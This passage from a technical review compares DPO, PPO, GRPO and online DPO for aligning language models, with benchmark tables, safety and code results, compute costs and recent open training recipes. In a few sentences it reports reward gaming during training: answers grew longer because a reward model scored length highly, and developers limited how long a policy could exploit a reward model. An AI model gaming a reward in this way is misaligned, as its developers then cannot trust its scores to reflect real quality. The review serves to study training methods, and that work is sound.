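The second task was summarising Reddit posts, and both methods started from the same fine-tuned GPT-J model. At a sampling temperature of zero, where the model always picks its most likely next token, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones in about 61% of comparisons and PPO's in 57%. At high temperatures, which add randomness, PPO's summaries could become as poor as those of the original GPT-J.

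People who compared the two methods' summaries directly chose DPO's 58% of the time. When GPT-4 judged the same comparison, DPO won 54% of the time if the prompt asked about conciseness and 47% if it did not. That 7-point difference is larger than the 4-point gap between the methods' win rates against human-written summaries.

The researchers also gave the two Reddit-trained models news articles to summarise. DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries and PPO won 26%, so DPO kept its advantage on unfamiliar text.

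The dialogue experiment provides little evidence about PPO. Rafailov and colleagues tested a PPO model published by others, but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the untuned Pythia 2.8B. They used best-of-128 sampling from a fine-tuned model as a stand-in for PPO. DPO matched or beat this stand-in, but a well-tuned PPO model might have done better than DPO.

### PPO with better settings

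In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) looked for settings that improve PPO. They rescaled the advantages (how much better each answer is than expected), used larger batches, and moved the reference model slowly towards the policy. The table shows the effect of adding these changes one after another. The first three columns give the percentage of programming problems in the APPS collection that a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama model solved within five attempts. The last gives the average score of Llama 2 7B's dialogue answers, computed by a reward model not used in training.

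| Training | Introductory | Interview | Competition | Dialogue score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 | 0.532 |
| PPO, batches of 64 | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 0.706 |
| + rescaled advantages | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 | 0.716 |
| + larger batches | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 | 0.716 |
| + moving reference | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 | 0.718 |

On code, PPO did worse than no reinforcement learning when its settings were poor, and clearly better when they were good. On dialogue, the settings hardly mattered. The best version of PPO did not use a frozen reference model.

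On the dialogue data, DPO scored 0.611 and tuned PPO scored 0.718. With GPT-4 as the judge, PPO's answers won 42% of direct comparisons and DPO's won 30%. In iterative DPO, the latest model generates new answers, a reward model labels them, and the latest model becomes the reference for the next round. This method scored 0.678 and lost to PPO by a smaller margin, 28% to 36%.

A safety experiment with Llama 2 7B shows that DPO can perform much worse when the preference data do not suit the starting model. With a starting model fine-tuned on general instructions, 55.4% of answers were safe after DPO and 99.5% after PPO. DPO's figure rose to 71.8% when the model was first fine-tuned on the safe answers in the preference data. Also discarding pairs in which both answers were safe or both were unsafe raised it to 95.8%. Iterative DPO reached 99.9%, but PPO's answers were still more helpful by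 the evaluation model's scores.

DPO did worst on code. On APPS, iterative DPO solved 34.2% of the introductory problems with the 34-billion-parameter model, fewer than fine-tuning alone. On CodeContest, which is harder, ordinary DPO solved no problems and often wrote meaningless fragments. Iterative DPO solved 3.2%, fine-tuning 15.2% and PPO 22.4%.

These code experiments used test cases instead of human preferences to judge whether a program was correct. PPO used the test results directly as its reward, while DPO had to learn from pairs of correct and incorrect programs. PPO's advantage also depended on model size. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PPO solved 29.4% of the introductory problems, slightly fewer than the 30.0% solved with fine-tuning.

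### The same data for both methods

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods by training the same model, Tülu 2 13B, on the same labelled pairs. The pairs came from five preference datasets, each cut to at most 60,908 pairs, and the results were averaged over 11 benchmarks. Before this training, the model scored 56.8.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
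| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| Anthropic dialogues | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO outperformed DPO on every dataset, by an average of 0.7 points, a statistically significant difference. The choice of data mattered far more. When Ivison and colleagues trained the same model with DPO on 14 datasets, its average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. With the worst data, the model scored well below where it had started.

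The differences on individual skills were larger than the small average difference. PPO was 2.9 points better than DPO at coding and 1.3 points better at reasoning, but 2.5 points worse on truthfulness. PPO-trained models wrote out their reasoning more often, which may explain their higher reasoning scores. PPO also led by 2.3 points on safety, but nearly all of this lead came from the Chatbot Arena data, on which PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. On the other four datasets, their safety scores differed by at most 0.7 points.

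PPO gives developers more choices than DPO, including the reward model and the training prompts, and these can improve or harm the model. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised the score on school mathematics from 53% to 58%, but the overall average only from 62.2 to 62.8. In a test with Llama 3 8B, DPO averaged 64.1, PPO 64.9, and PPO with the larger reward model 65.8. But adding mathematics and coding prompts to PPO's training lowered the average to 58.9, below DPO's.

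### The same loss on old and new answers

PPO and ordinary DPO differ in their losses and in whether they train on new answers from the policy. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) separated these factors by using the IPO loss for both online and offline training.

The researchers used an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the standard of quality and relabelled four public datasets with it. They trained the offline policy directly on the new labels. For online training, they first fitted a smaller preference model to the same labels, then used it to judge pairs of answers that the policy generated during training. The policies and the smaller preference model had 770 million parameters each.

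Online training generally gave better answers than offline training at the same KL divergence from the starting model, and its best results were better on all four datasets. The gap was largest for summaries and helpful dialogue. The researchers tried many settings for offline training but only one for online training, so better tuning does not explain online training's lead. Online training also did better in Swamy and colleagues' experiment with the DPO loss, described earlier.

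Tang and colleagues then tested several explanations:

- **Wider coverage.** They saved every pair from the online run, shuffled the pairs, and trained a new policy on them offline. This helped little on three of the datasets, although it nearly closed the gap on Chatbot Arena. Training on the pairs in their original order would have repeated the online run exactly, and slight shuffling did no harm. So it matters when the policy sees an answer, as well as which answers it sees.
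- **Better answers.** They trained offline on pairs written by the final online policy, which was far better than the starting model. The result barely improved on the starting model. Offline training worked better when at least one answer in each pair came from the starting model.
- **Better ranking.** The separate preference model ranked pairs more accurately than the offline policies did. But offline policies that ranked pairs more accurately did not write better answers.
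- **Larger policies.** Policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap only slowly.

The evidence suggests that on-policy data (answers the policy is currently likely to write) matters. The experiment used neither PPO nor the DPO loss, so it can't be used to compare the two.

### Online and semi-online DPO

In online DPO, the policy writes several answers to each prompt, a judge picks a better and a worse one, and the policy trains on that pair with the DPO loss before writing more. The judge can be a reward model, a program that checks answers, or another language model, as in OAIF, a method described in the survey by Liu and colleagues. Semi-online DPO saves time by updating the copy of the policy that writes answers only once every several training steps.

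Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied the number of steps, s, between these replacements. Fully online training has s = 1, and in offline training the starting model writes all the answers. They compared both with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a simpler variant of PPO. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt, raises the probability of those that score above the group's average, and lowers that of the rest.

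Separate Llama 3.1 8B models were trained for mathematics and for everyday requests. A program checked the mathematical answers, and a reward model scored the other replies. Math500 scores are percentages of correct answers. On AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard, versions of GPT-4 judged the replies.

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
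| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 100 | 58.9 | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO, s = 5 | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Online DPO matched GRPO on Math500, where offline DPO did worse, and beat it on AlpacaEval. On Arena-Hard, it closed about three quarters of the gap between offline DPO and GRPO. Semi-online DPO did nearly as well as online DPO in most cases, although with s = 10 it closed only 30% of the gap on Arena-Hard. Replacing the copy every 100 steps was enough for mathematics but made training unstable on everyday requests.

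The offline runs already used the starting model's own answers, scored in the same way, so the difference between offline and online DPO comes from how recent the answers were. With new answers, neither DPO nor GRPO was consistently better. RLHF's usual lead therefore seems to come more from DPO's use of fixed answers than from its loss. This does not fit Xu and colleagues' results on code, where iterative DPO failed even with reliable feedback from tests. But they collected new answers less often and, when the model found no correct program, used one from the dataset as the chosen answer. Their tasks and models also differed, so it is unclear which of these differences mattered.

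A frozen reference could be a handicap in online DPO. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained on mathematics, answers were more likely to become extremely short and less accurate if the reference stayed fixed. Updating the reference along with the copy of the model that wrote the answers reduced this risk. Adding an imitation loss on the chosen answers did not help, probably because those answers were not losing much probability.

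Training on newly generated answers does not protect a model from a flawed reward. During training on everyday requests, answers grew longer because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores, so the researchers used a length-adjusted score to choose among saved versions of the model. This training also reduced the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Training on everyday requests and maths together gave a score of 57.3, which suggests that the remedy for lost skills was to include them in training.

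### Costs

PPO training usually involves four models: the policy, the reference, the reward model and a value model, which predicts how much reward an unfinished answer will earn. DPO needs only the policy and the reference, and it avoids the slow generation of answers during training. The reference does not have to stay in memory if developers compute its log-probabilities in advance. *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024) describes doing this for one offline stage of DPO and two online rounds.

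Like RLHF, online DPO requires a judge and newly generated answers, so it loses much of ordinary DPO's savings in compute. But each update needs less memory than in GRPO, because online DPO trains on only two answers per prompt instead of a whole group. Semi-online DPO can generate the answers for many steps in parallel, because the copy of the model that generates them stays fixed during those steps.

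Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that during reinforcement learning for their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, 20 machines generated answers while 8 updated the policy, and those 8 spent three quarters of their time waiting. They estimate that generation used about 5 times as much computation as training for this model, and 14 times as much for the 7-billion-parameter one.

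A complete set of DPO runs at different learning rates took about 18 hours, with 64 GPUs per run, so each run used at most about 1,150 GPU-hours. The main reinforcement learning run took about five days, and a later extension took another 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours. This gap in compute is larger than is usual between DPO and RLHF, because the reasoning model's answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens. The DPO figure also leaves out the compute used to generate the preference pairs.

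DPO needs tuning too. The developers of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 tried five learning rates for DPO, according to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025). For OLMo 3, Ettinger and colleagues also varied the number of preference pairs, because they had found it important to stop early. Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO training suddenly diverge, and fixed this partly by changing an optimiser setting. Still, developers can repeat a short offline run many times with the compute needed for one long reinforcement learning run.

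### What developers use now

Most developers of successful models publish few details of this stage of training, as *Tulu 3* (2024) notes, so the best evidence comes from open projects. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) write in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* that developers use online reinforcement learning for mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers, and preference optimisation for open-ended requests.

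The open recipes for Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 all use supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. For OLMo 3's reasoning models, the two Qwen3 models mentioned earlier generated all the answers used for DPO, so that stage was entirely offline. Ettinger and colleagues still report that DPO improved the models beyond supervised fine-tuning and prepared them for reinforcement learning. Offline DPO can evidently be useful as a middle stage, even if online training would work better at the end.

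Mistral reverses the order for its Ministral 3 reasoning models. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes online DPO as the last stage, after reinforcement learning, to improve conversation and bring the model closer to users' preferences. The developers remove the written reasoning from the policy's answers before a reward model scores them. The versions that do not reason at length also go through online DPO.

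Other recent recipes leave DPO out. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes going straight from supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning, using only tasks that a program can check. The developers wanted to avoid a reward model whose errors might dominate training. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes training on a reward model's scores with GRPO, so that the reward applies to the policy's own answers. The developers put this stage last to limit the time the policy has to exploit the reward model. They also left out prompts with complex instructions, which the reward model could not judge reliably.

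The reference penalty is no longer standard in reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Ettinger and colleagues removed it for OLMo 3, call this common practice, and report that removing it caused neither over-optimisation nor instability. Not all of their rewards were checkable, because about a fifth of the prompts for the reasoning models were general chat, and another language model scored those answers. Their method still limits how much the policy can change in response to each batch of answers. However, it compares the policy with a recent version of itself, which is updated during training, so the loss does not tie the policy to the model produced by the DPO stage.

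Practice varies, however. Lanchantin and colleagues kept a KL term in their GRPO loss, and Lambert says most RLHF implementations still include one. Standard DPO keeps the reference model in its loss, although iterative and online versions may use a recent copy of the policy as the reference.
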